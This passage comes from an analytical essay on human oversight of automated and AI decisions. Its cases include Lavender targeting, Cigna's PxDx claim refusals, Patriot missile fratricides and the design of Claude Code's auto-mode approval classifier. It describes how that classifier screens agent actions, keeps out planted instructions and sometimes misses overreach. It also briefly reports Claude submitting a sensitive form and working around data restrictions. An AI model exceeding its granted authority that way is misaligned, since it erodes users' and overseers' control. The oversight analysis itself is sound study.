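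The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. It calls this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject software's advice despite good reason to follow it. The figure probably overstates their distrust. The public's rate is based on 1,592 trials, which is close to the expected total of about 1,560 trials with AI advice (702 people, five easy rounds each, AI advice in four of the nine conditions). The count therefore seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and so had nothing to change, although the paper describes a filter for contradictory advice.

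### When the combination helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are directly relevant to approvals.

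People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (by 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (by 0.54). In one study that used the same design for several tasks, people alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to overrule the software, which means a high *a* and a low *b* in the notation above.

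Newer models have not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Gains were larger where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though other features of those experiments may explain this correlation.

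A puzzle experiment shows how both results can hold at once. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave secretly set a chatbot to give right or wrong answers and let participants consult it. According to PsyPost, people without the chatbot got about 46% right. Those with access scored 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. If the same rates held for a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people using it would score 67%, which is higher than the 46% for people without it but lower than the chatbot's 90%.

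An organisation with a very accurate model can sometimes improve its average accuracy by removing its reviewers. But reviewers are also there to catch failures that no test included, such as those caused by a change in the law that the model doesn't reflect, and the experiments provide little evidence of how well people catch them.

### Lavender

Lavender is software that the Israeli army has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that it had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, to check that the person was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). The report gave an error rate of 10%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were anonymous and that it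 could not verify their accounts.

In a published reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It later called the claim that such tools select targets autonomously "completely false".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Abraham's sources described people approving targets, so denying that the software selects them autonomously does not answer the charge that the approvals were empty. A directive is evidence only of what analysts were supposed to do. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible, but leaves open whether anyone analysed and vetted the targets after the software's initial assessment. If another team did, the 20 seconds might cover only one stage of a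 longer process.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds was "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, analysts may have accepted the software's output because they were ordered to, not because of automation bias. In that case, the commander who gave the order decided to tolerate a given error rate.

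The reported check would be inadequate even if it took 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people marked are not militants. Confirming that a target is male would catch the women among those 100, but for male targets the approval would add no information about whether they are civilians or fighters.

### Cigna's PxDx reviews

The US health insurer Cigna faced a similar accusation over a system called PxDx, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that the company accepts for it. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had used the system to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said doctors signed off refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files.

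Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures, that the review happens after treatment and so does not deny anyone care, and that the system only matches codes and does not use AI.

The first point may well be true of the claims that PxDx pays, but it doesn't address how doctors reviewed the claims it refused. A patient who has already had a test can still receive the bill. The last point suggests that empty approvals do not depend on advanced AI, since a list of matching codes can lead to approvals this quick. A doctor who signs a batch unread adds nothing to the accuracy of the list, whatever software produced it.

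The signature would not be a medical judgement even if, as Cigna could argue, a doctor has nothing to judge when a code is plainly on the wrong list. That argument would be a reason to let the software refuse such claims openly and to tell the patient that it had. A patient can appeal and obtain a fuller review, but only 5% would do so, according to an estimate in one of the documents.

### Do explanations help?

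An explanation gives the reviewer something to check. In the 2026 meta-analysis, AI that explained its output was associated with larger gains over people alone, but the 2024 analysis found no significant effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites one in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

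*Trusting the Tool* offers a way to reconcile these results by proposing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer can check "The policy ended on 3 March, see page 2" in seconds. Checking "The pattern of treatment is unusual for this injury" takes nearly as long as assessing the claim, and the explanation may simply sound convincing. Even a clear explanation may not be enough. In the hiring and lending experiment, the screen showed how each applicant's gender and nationality had affected the model's grade, yet the professionals followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one.

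### Forced delay

Software could block an approval until the file has been open for, say, a minute. This would rule out batch sign-offs like those reported at Cigna. It would also make it harder for managers to set quotas that leave no time to read.

It is less certain that a compulsory wait would improve judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed, because some studies find that people rely on automation more when rushed and others find that they rely on it less. These studies also concern too little time, which differs from a compulsory wait because a reviewer can spend the wait looking at something else. For the 552 flagged claims, a wait of one minute each would take up 9.2 of the reviewers' 40 hours if they had nothing useful to do during it, and a military unit under attack may not be able to wait at all.

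### A second reviewer

The mammogram study allows a rough estimate of what a second reader could add. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time. If two such readers erred independently, at least one would be right in 36% of these cases. For two very experienced readers, the figure would be about 70%. Real pairs would probably do worse, because the same wrong suggestion misleads both, and each may be less careful, believing that the other is checking.

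The gain also depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. If both must approve a refusal, one alert reviewer can stop a wrong one, but either may also overturn a correct one by mistake. A second reviewer who has not seen the recommendation, or who has documents the first lacked, should add more than one who sees the same screen. Beck and colleagues found that people sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, so choosing a second reviewer whose attitude to AI differs from the first's may also help. Using two reviewers roughly doubles the staff time.

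### Recording the human's view first

The reviewer can also record a view before seeing the model's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. An insurer can then also measure the model's influence by counting how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes this count as a way to separate automation bias from mistakes the reviewer would have made anyway.

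Having people form their own judgement before they see AI advice may help less than one would hope. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors received AI advice either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. In the aircraft experiments, all participants answered before seeing any advice, and some still switched to wrong answers. Others may have stuck to a wrong first answer because they had already committed to it.

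In the claims system, every claim in the reviewers' queue is there because the model proposed refusing it, so reviewers know the recommendation before they open the file. The insurer could hide the recommendation by mixing in claims that the model did not flag, much as seeded-error tests insert cases with known wrong recommendations. Adding an equal number would raise the work from 40 hours a month to about 80. Adding fewer would take less time, but reviewers would soon learn that most files in the queue came with a proposed refusal.

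## Authority given in advance to software that acts

A standing permission is authority that someone gives in advance for a class of actions, so that nobody has to approve each one. The insurer's software has standing permission to pay every claim the model doesn't flag, and makes about 9,500 payments a month this way. An approval covers a single action. A veto works only if its holder is watching, knows what to look for and has time to react. Many systems combine a standing permission with a veto, so it matters whether the veto meets these conditions.

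A standing permission is a real delegation only if it specifies which actions it covers, how large or frequent they may be, how long it lasts and what sends a matter back to a person. It must also come from a named person who has the right to grant it and will answer for the results. A manager who tells an agent to "deal with the small claims" leaves very little that anyone could check later. An insurer's head of claims might instead let the software pay dental claims of up to £500 each and £40,000 a day in total until 31 March, and require it to ask for approval whenever a claimant's bank details have changed in the past month.

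Suppose a fault makes every claim look like a valid £500 dental bill. The limit on single payments would never take effect, and 9,500 payments would cost £4.75 million, but the limit on the daily total would stop the software after 80 payments.

People often use an agent instead of a fixed rule because nobody can foresee every case. A manager can let the agent choose its methods and still limit what it may spend, delete or disclose.

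### The Patriot missile system

The US Army has used the Patriot air-defence system since the 1980s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley draws on more than 35 years' experience with the system as an engineering psychologist. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless someone halts it, so the operator has only a veto.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where misidentification is more likely. The Army's early guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step of an engagement.

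During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed allied aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the aircraft did not respond to the battery's electronic identification request. The battery fired in self-defence, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

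Commanders then had units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was meant to give people a chance to check again before firing. In April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at a battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18.

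In Baum and Laux's terms, the standby order had turned the crews from a switch into a gate, since nothing could fire without a human act. The launch followed a human order that opened the gate, but the director who gave it meant something else by it and had not decided to fire. The order in effect activated a standing permission whose terms the director did not have in mind.

Central Command's public finding instead emphasised that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Both accounts could be right. The mistake helps to explain why nobody stopped the engagement, but it doesn't explain how an order to get ready became an order to fire.

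### Operators, settings and time to veto

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command concluded the Tornado's identification transponder had failed and the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) also found a transponder fault, but it listed several other contributory factors. One was that the battery's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were set to cover the many types available worldwide. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The permission to fire in self-defence therefore applied too broadly.

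The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, though a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile could not safely wait. They could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the US. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was isolated from headquarters, not that the system fired automatically. According to the Ministry, the crew launched the missile, so they may have approved the launch in a hurry rather than failed to veto it.

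The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. But it found the system's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, poorly suited to a war with nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights. Two mistaken engagements amount to about one for every 20,000 flights, yet they made up 18% of all US Patriot engagements. The rate per flight is only rough, since many aircraft never came near a battery. Still, it shows that a system can engage very few of the friendly aircraft that fly and be wrong about a large share of its targets.

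An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. Operators can abort a missile in flight, and the board held that there had been enough evidence to do so. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) calls this judgement hindsight and traces the operators' failings to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. It quotes the Army's classified inquiry, which described the system as "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. The board was right that the director formally had a veto, but that seems a weak basis for blame if the director did not realise there was anything to veto until after launch.

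After the second incident, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval, so the change in effect took Patriot out of the fight, though by luck no more missiles came. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training. The Army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley still considered their training too short.

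### How software checks an agent's actions

Agents in companies raise the same questions, usually with less at stake per action but far more actions. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests such as "run this command" or "fetch this page" that the surrounding software carries out or refuses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the checks in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. In manual mode, the user approves commands and changes to files one at a time. In auto mode, another model does most of the approving:

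1. The software compares the call with a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and with rules the user has written, such as "always allow the code formatter". If the call matches, it goes ahead.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because developers can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the call. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second pass reasons at more length about anything the first pass flags.
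4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. If the agent is running where there is nobody to ask, the software shuts it down.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action, and keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. The classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, does not authorise the agent to delete copies of the code on a shared server.

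The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted something the user said too broadly. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as consent to overwrite the change's history, a mistake a human assistant could also make with an instruction that vague.

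### When one agent instructs another

Suppose a claims manager asks an agent to list every claim that has waited more than 30 days, and the agent tells a second agent to pay them. The second agent receives this as its user's instruction, so the payments look authorised although no person asked for them. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks the task at the hand-off, when it can still compare the task with what the user said, and can stop the hand-off. It checks again when the second agent returns its results, in case something that agent read diverted it, but this check only attaches a warning to the results.

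An agent should not be able to pass on more authority than it has. If *P*₀ is the set of actions the user may authorise, and *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the sets that each agent in the chain receives, then

*P*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, describes credentials that enforce the rule cryptographically. It adds that the choice of scope may depend on a model, in which case the cryptography could protect a limit that no person chose.

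The rule also doesn't limit totals. An agent with permission to spend £1,000 could give five others the same permission. None of them would have wider permission than the first agent, but together they could spend £5,000. To prevent this, the software has to keep a running total for the whole group. A manager who revokes a permission also can't always assume that the agent has stopped working for everyone else. In VERA, one of the proposals in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a shared agent stays accessible as long as at least one independent line of authority remains valid.

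An outside organisation, such as a hospital that receives an agent's request for a claimant's records, has to know whom the agent represents and what that person has allowed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes authenticated delegation, which lets a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for specific actions. The user creates a digital authorisation, which the hospital's software checks before it releases any records. The paper compares this to the way a calendar application already gets access to someone's calendar.

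Such a credential could show that the insurer's employee had allowed the agent to request medical records, but not that the employee wanted this claimant's records or had thought about the permission before granting it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where the access Claude had been given differed from the authority it was meant to have. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data, with what the company calls minimal real-world impact.

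### How people use approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts; an earlier post gave 93%. As with the insurer's reviewers, a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. A more telling figure is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading the plans.

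Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which the software would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

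Testers stopped only six of the commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, and people protecting their own files might take more care. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption, but the size of the gap makes it hard to dismiss the result for that reason.

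Many users avoid the prompts by granting standing permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter rule permits almost as much as allowing any command, because a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These delegations have no real limits, and auto mode suspends the broadest of them while it runs.

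People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

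That is plausible, but an interruption need not be a safety check. In a sample of interruptions that Claude sorted by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users also have more chance to interrupt if they let the agent work longer between approvals. The figures do not measure how often an interruption prevented harm, or how much harm occurred while nobody was watching.

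### When the software should ask

When software asks permission for every action, the questions take so much time and so rarely reveal a problem that people start approving them out of habit. If it seldom asks, people may read each question carefully, but the software decides almost everything else. The table shows how the number of questions varies under different rules for when the software must ask. It uses two rates that Anthropic published for different groups of users, so the comparison is only illustrative. The time estimates assume 15 seconds per question.

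| The software asks about | Questions per 10,000 actions | Time needed | What goes ahead without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 42 hours | Nothing |
| Every irreversible action | 80 | 20 minutes | Harm that people could undo if they noticed it |
| Every action the classifier blocks | About 40 false alarms, plus the dangers it catches | 10 minutes or a little more | Dangers the classifier misses |

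Having software ask for approval based on an action's consequences is appealing because people would see the £50,000 payment but not the £50 one. But the software has to estimate the consequences first, and the action alone may not reveal them. For example, sending code is routine if it goes to a company's private store but a leak if it goes to a public site. Claude Code's classifier now checks whether the destination is public or private before it decides. Small actions can also add up, so a rule based on consequences needs a limit on the total.

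Reversibility is often easier to judge. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls from its business customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though Claude made the classifications and could not always tell whether an action was real. But an action is reversible in practice only if someone notices the mistake while it can still be undone. If the insurer can recall a payment for 24 hours but checks its accounts monthly, it will find most wrong payments too late to recall them. Patriot's operators could abort a missile in flight, but the missile still hit the F/A-18.

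The agent could also ask when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. Asking can bring up questions that no fixed rule covers, such as which of two similarly named jobs a user wants to cancel. But the worst mistakes may not involve any doubt. An agent that wrongly believes a shared database is a test copy has no reason to ask before deleting it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

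It seems best for software to ask additional questions when uncertainty is high, but to always ask those that the size or permanence of an action requires. It could also ask users to approve a plan before the agent acts, since they appear to read plans more closely than single commands. Approving a plan gives the agent temporary permission in advance for the steps in it, so the software would still have to check that the agent keeps to them.

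It can still be unclear who granted the permission. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. Judging by the experimental evidence, many users are probably safer as a result. But a user who never chose a mode now has a standing permission whose terms Anthropic largely wrote. Companies can avoid this by having an administrator set the mode for everyone, so that at least one person has chosen it.

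## Meaningful human control and responsibility

Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he called on the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons, according to Wood (2026). Moyes wanted people to have this control over each attack. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, credit the group with distinguishing meaningful control from perfunctory control, in which someone presses a button without being able to interpret the information behind it. But Article 36 at first gave little detail about what would count as meaningful, and states have never agreed on a definition.

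DiNapoli compares four definitions published between 2014 and 2017 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, a think tank), Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

| Organisation | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2014 | The full situation in the target area | Deliberate about the target and the likely side effects, react to changes, and abort quickly | |
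| CNAS, 2015 | Enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful | Make an informed, conscious decision | Testing and training are good enough to ensure effective control |
| Article 36, 2016 | The intended outcome, the technology and the context | Judge and act in time, and possibly intervene | The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, and someone is accountable |
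| ICRC, 2017 | The weapon, its surroundings and how the two interact | Supervise and intervene | The weapon is predictable, and limits apply to its tasks, targets, area and duration |

All of these definitions except the CNAS one require that someone can intervene. DiNapoli thinks this is too strict for weapons, because at least 30 countries already use autonomous or semi-autonomous defensive systems. A decision-support system meets this requirement easily. Nothing happens until a person acts, so someone can always intervene, even someone who knows nothing about the target. What the person has to know therefore matters much more for these systems.

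Under DiNapoli's shorter test, control is generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes. DiNapoli gives the example of an analyst who carefully words a request to an AI platform for ten priority targets. If the platform's developers don't understand how it arrives at its list, the analyst has only an illusion of control. This standard could be hard for language models to meet, since developers can test them at length and still be unable to explain a particular output.

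The UN expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suspects that some states found "meaningful human control" too political, but regards the new phrase as a later version of the same idea.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven wrote that policymakers and engineers still lacked a detailed theory of meaningful human control, and they proposed one with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use. This person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The theory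 builds on an older account of free action, in which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons.

The insurer in the claims example has a reason to pay valid claims. If its scoring model flags claims because a hospital's name is misspelt, the model doesn't track that reason. Tracing fails if neither the manager who set the threshold nor anyone else at the insurer or the supplier knows how many valid claims the model flags.

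Wood argues that the tracking condition is too strict, using the example of an office thermostat that learns what temperature feels right to its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, although a colleague with a medical condition is about to visit and could become ill in the cold. The thermostat has not responded to the moral reason for keeping the room warm, but Wood thinks it is still under the owner's control and that the owner has simply forgotten a duty.

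A defender of the tracking condition could reply that the system includes both the owner and the thermostat, and that together they failed to respond to the colleague's needs. This reply saves the condition but makes it very demanding, because any careless act would then count as a loss of control. Wood's distinction between losing control and neglecting a duty seems worth keeping, partly because the two call for different remedies. For example, a better thermostat would do little to help a forgetful owner unless it also gave reminders.

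### The US standard of human judgement

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, avoids the word "control". Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Wood, this involves, among other things, a system that trained operators can readily understand, a clear display of its status, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. DiNapoli adds that the directive requires realistic testing before the weapon enters service and training that covers the limits of its autonomy.

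The word "appropriate" sets no fixed minimum for human judgement. The level appropriate for shooting down a rocket might differ from the level appropriate for attacking a building. The US has repeatedly rejected meaningful human control in international talks, and DiNapoli thinks it has sometimes read "control" too narrowly, to mean steering by hand. DiNapoli also thinks the Pentagon already applies something like meaningful human control, though in a disjointed form.

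The 2023 directive has a large gap for the systems discussed here. DiNapoli cites an Army law-of-war adviser, Michael Meier, who points out that software that only nominates targets, such as Israel's Gospel, is not a weapon system. The directive therefore doesn't govern such software unless it is part of a weapon, and the software may never receive the legal review that new weapons get. On this reading, the Maven Smart System would fall outside the directive when it proposes a target and a person orders the strike by other means. A rewrite of the directive, ordered in June 2026, could change its wording and scope.

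### The argument that people keep control

Officials and suppliers often defend decision-support systems by saying that a person gives the order.

1. No strike goes ahead unless a person authorises it.
2. That person is free to refuse.
3. Someone who is free to authorise or refuse a strike controls whether it happens.
4. Therefore people keep control of every strike.

Public accounts of Maven support the claim that a person authorises every strike, but one authorisation might cover a whole list. A commander who approves 300 targets in one sitting has authorised each strike in much the same way as a manager who signs a payroll has approved each salary. This can be a good use of authority if somebody competent has checked the entries, but then the commander's signature is not enough to show control, because control depends on the people who did the checking.

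Whether the person is free to refuse depends on what happens to people who do. Amoroso and colleagues describe an incentive to follow the software, because an operator who wrongly overrides it will take the blame personally, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the software. One Israeli source told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Soldiers' duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders gives little protection if nothing on the screen suggests that the target is unlawful, though defenders may answer that soldiers have always had this duty while working under pressure from their superiors.

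It is more doubtful that a person who makes the choice also has control. An officer who believes that a building is an ammunition store controls whether a missile is fired, but the officer's choice doesn't determine whether it hits a store or a clinic. Defenders can point out that generals acted on wrong maps long before computers existed, and nobody thought the maps had made the decisions. This is a good answer to the claim that the software made the decision, but it doesn't establish meaningful control, because a general with a wrong map lacks that too.

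The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the officer holds decision authority and has to answer for the strike. Critics of military AI mostly accept this. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The argument that people lose control

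The opposing argument begins from the quality of the approval.

1. Meaningful control of a strike requires understanding, enough time and real alternatives.
2. Systems that propose targets at great speed and scale deprive the approving officer of at least one of these.
3. Nobody else in the process makes up for the loss.
4. Therefore nobody has meaningful control of the strike.

People who make this argument often leave out the third step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

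Wood would object to the requirements for meaningful human control, at least if they mean that someone must supervise the system while it operates. People can exercise control in advance by limiting where a weapon goes, how long it operates and what it may attack. Wood calls definitions that demand live supervision "bans in disguise", since no fully autonomous weapon could meet them. DiNapoli argues that the understanding a person needs depends on their position. A mortar crew, for example, doesn't need to know Newtonian physics.

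These objections weaken the requirements without removing them. A mortar crew knows roughly where the shell will land, but an officer who approves a target without knowing whether the intelligence is two weeks or ten years old can predict the result much less accurately. Wood also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems onto which a person offloads it. By that test, an officer who lets software choose a target and then signs off on it might be in a worse position than one who sends an autonomous weapon against a narrow class of warships.

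The evidence for the claim about speed is stronger for some uses than for others. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish situations in which time is already short from those in which commanders make it short. Nuclear early warning belongs to the first group, because a missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Supporters of AI hope that faster detection would give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that someone would have to check the warning, which could take at least as much time as the faster detection saved.

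Even a very accurate system would need checking, as a rough calculation shows. If the software assessed 10,000 sensor events a year and wrongly reported an attack once in every 100,000, it would raise a false alarm about once a decade. No country has launched a nuclear missile attack, so any given alarm would probably be false. Overall accuracy also doesn't show which alarms are false. Amoroso and colleagues add that these models can make errors a human observer would never make, and that their reasoning is hard to inspect in a few minutes.

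Their example of pressure that commanders create is Gaza, where a source said that automation had raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. Staff compared the work to a factory. As with Maven, though, commanders could have used the faster software to give their staff more time per target. People can also run out of time without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

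So the second premise is about how armies use these systems, and it can hold for some units but not others. It is probably often true. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein calls the time operators have to review targets "exceedingly small". Planners may have done much of the work for the first day in Iran over the preceding months, but that explains less of the targeting on later days. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

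DiNapoli's account also provides an objection to the unstated third step. People can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and if they have less control in one role, they need more in another. When the C-RAM system fires at a rocket without human input, it applies judgements that engineers made beforehand. If testers know how often a target-finding model is wrong in a given terrain, and commanders limit its use accordingly, a hurried approval matters less.

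The Red Cross has doubted whether control at the design stage can be enough. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the work at that stage is often not done, because armies are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them, and data from one war may be a poor guide to another. If this is right, control is weak both at the design stage and when a person authorises a strike. This would show that control can be lost even when a person authorises every strike, but not that it always is, so the loss still has to be shown for a particular system.

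### An extended standard and a moratorium

Amoroso and colleagues want the standard to cover decision-support systems. They start from the Red Cross's position on autonomous weapons, which would have people able to judge whether the weapon is confined to lawful targets and to intervene if necessary. Their extended version requires that people are in a position to

- assess whether the software's perceptions are true,
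- form well-informed judgements about its recommendations,
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and
- filter its information and advice.

The paper suggests three ways to achieve this. Designers should slow the process down at high-stakes decision points and flag situations where people are likely to rely on the software too much. Armies should define who is responsible for what at each stage, from design to operation. Training should encourage scepticism as well as familiarity with the controls. The paper presents a treaty as the best way to establish the standard but unlikely to come from current diplomacy, so it recommends writing the standard into military manuals and national doctrine as the next best option.

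This standard is more useful for Maven than one written for weapons, but it has two weaknesses. "In a position to assess" can mean anything from having a link to the original image to having an hour to study it. The wording also focuses on what the model perceives and recommends, although a model can accurately pass on a mistake already in a database.

Human Rights Watch goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states guarantee, among other things, that the speed and scale of operations stay within what users can mentally handle, that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice, and that all the systems involved are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. But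 the group argues that an army that has chosen a method that leaves no time for checks shouldn't be able to use the lack of time as an excuse.

The legal point is persuasive and doesn't depend on the moratorium, which is harder to assess. The moratorium could last indefinitely because today's neural networks may never be fully explainable, though supporters would say that this lack of explainability is a reason to keep such models away from targeting. It could also rule out helpful uses, such as software that only removes targets from a list, for example because a school has opened nearby. Such software might not count as the "basis" of a targeting decision, but the wording leaves this open.

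### Command instead of control

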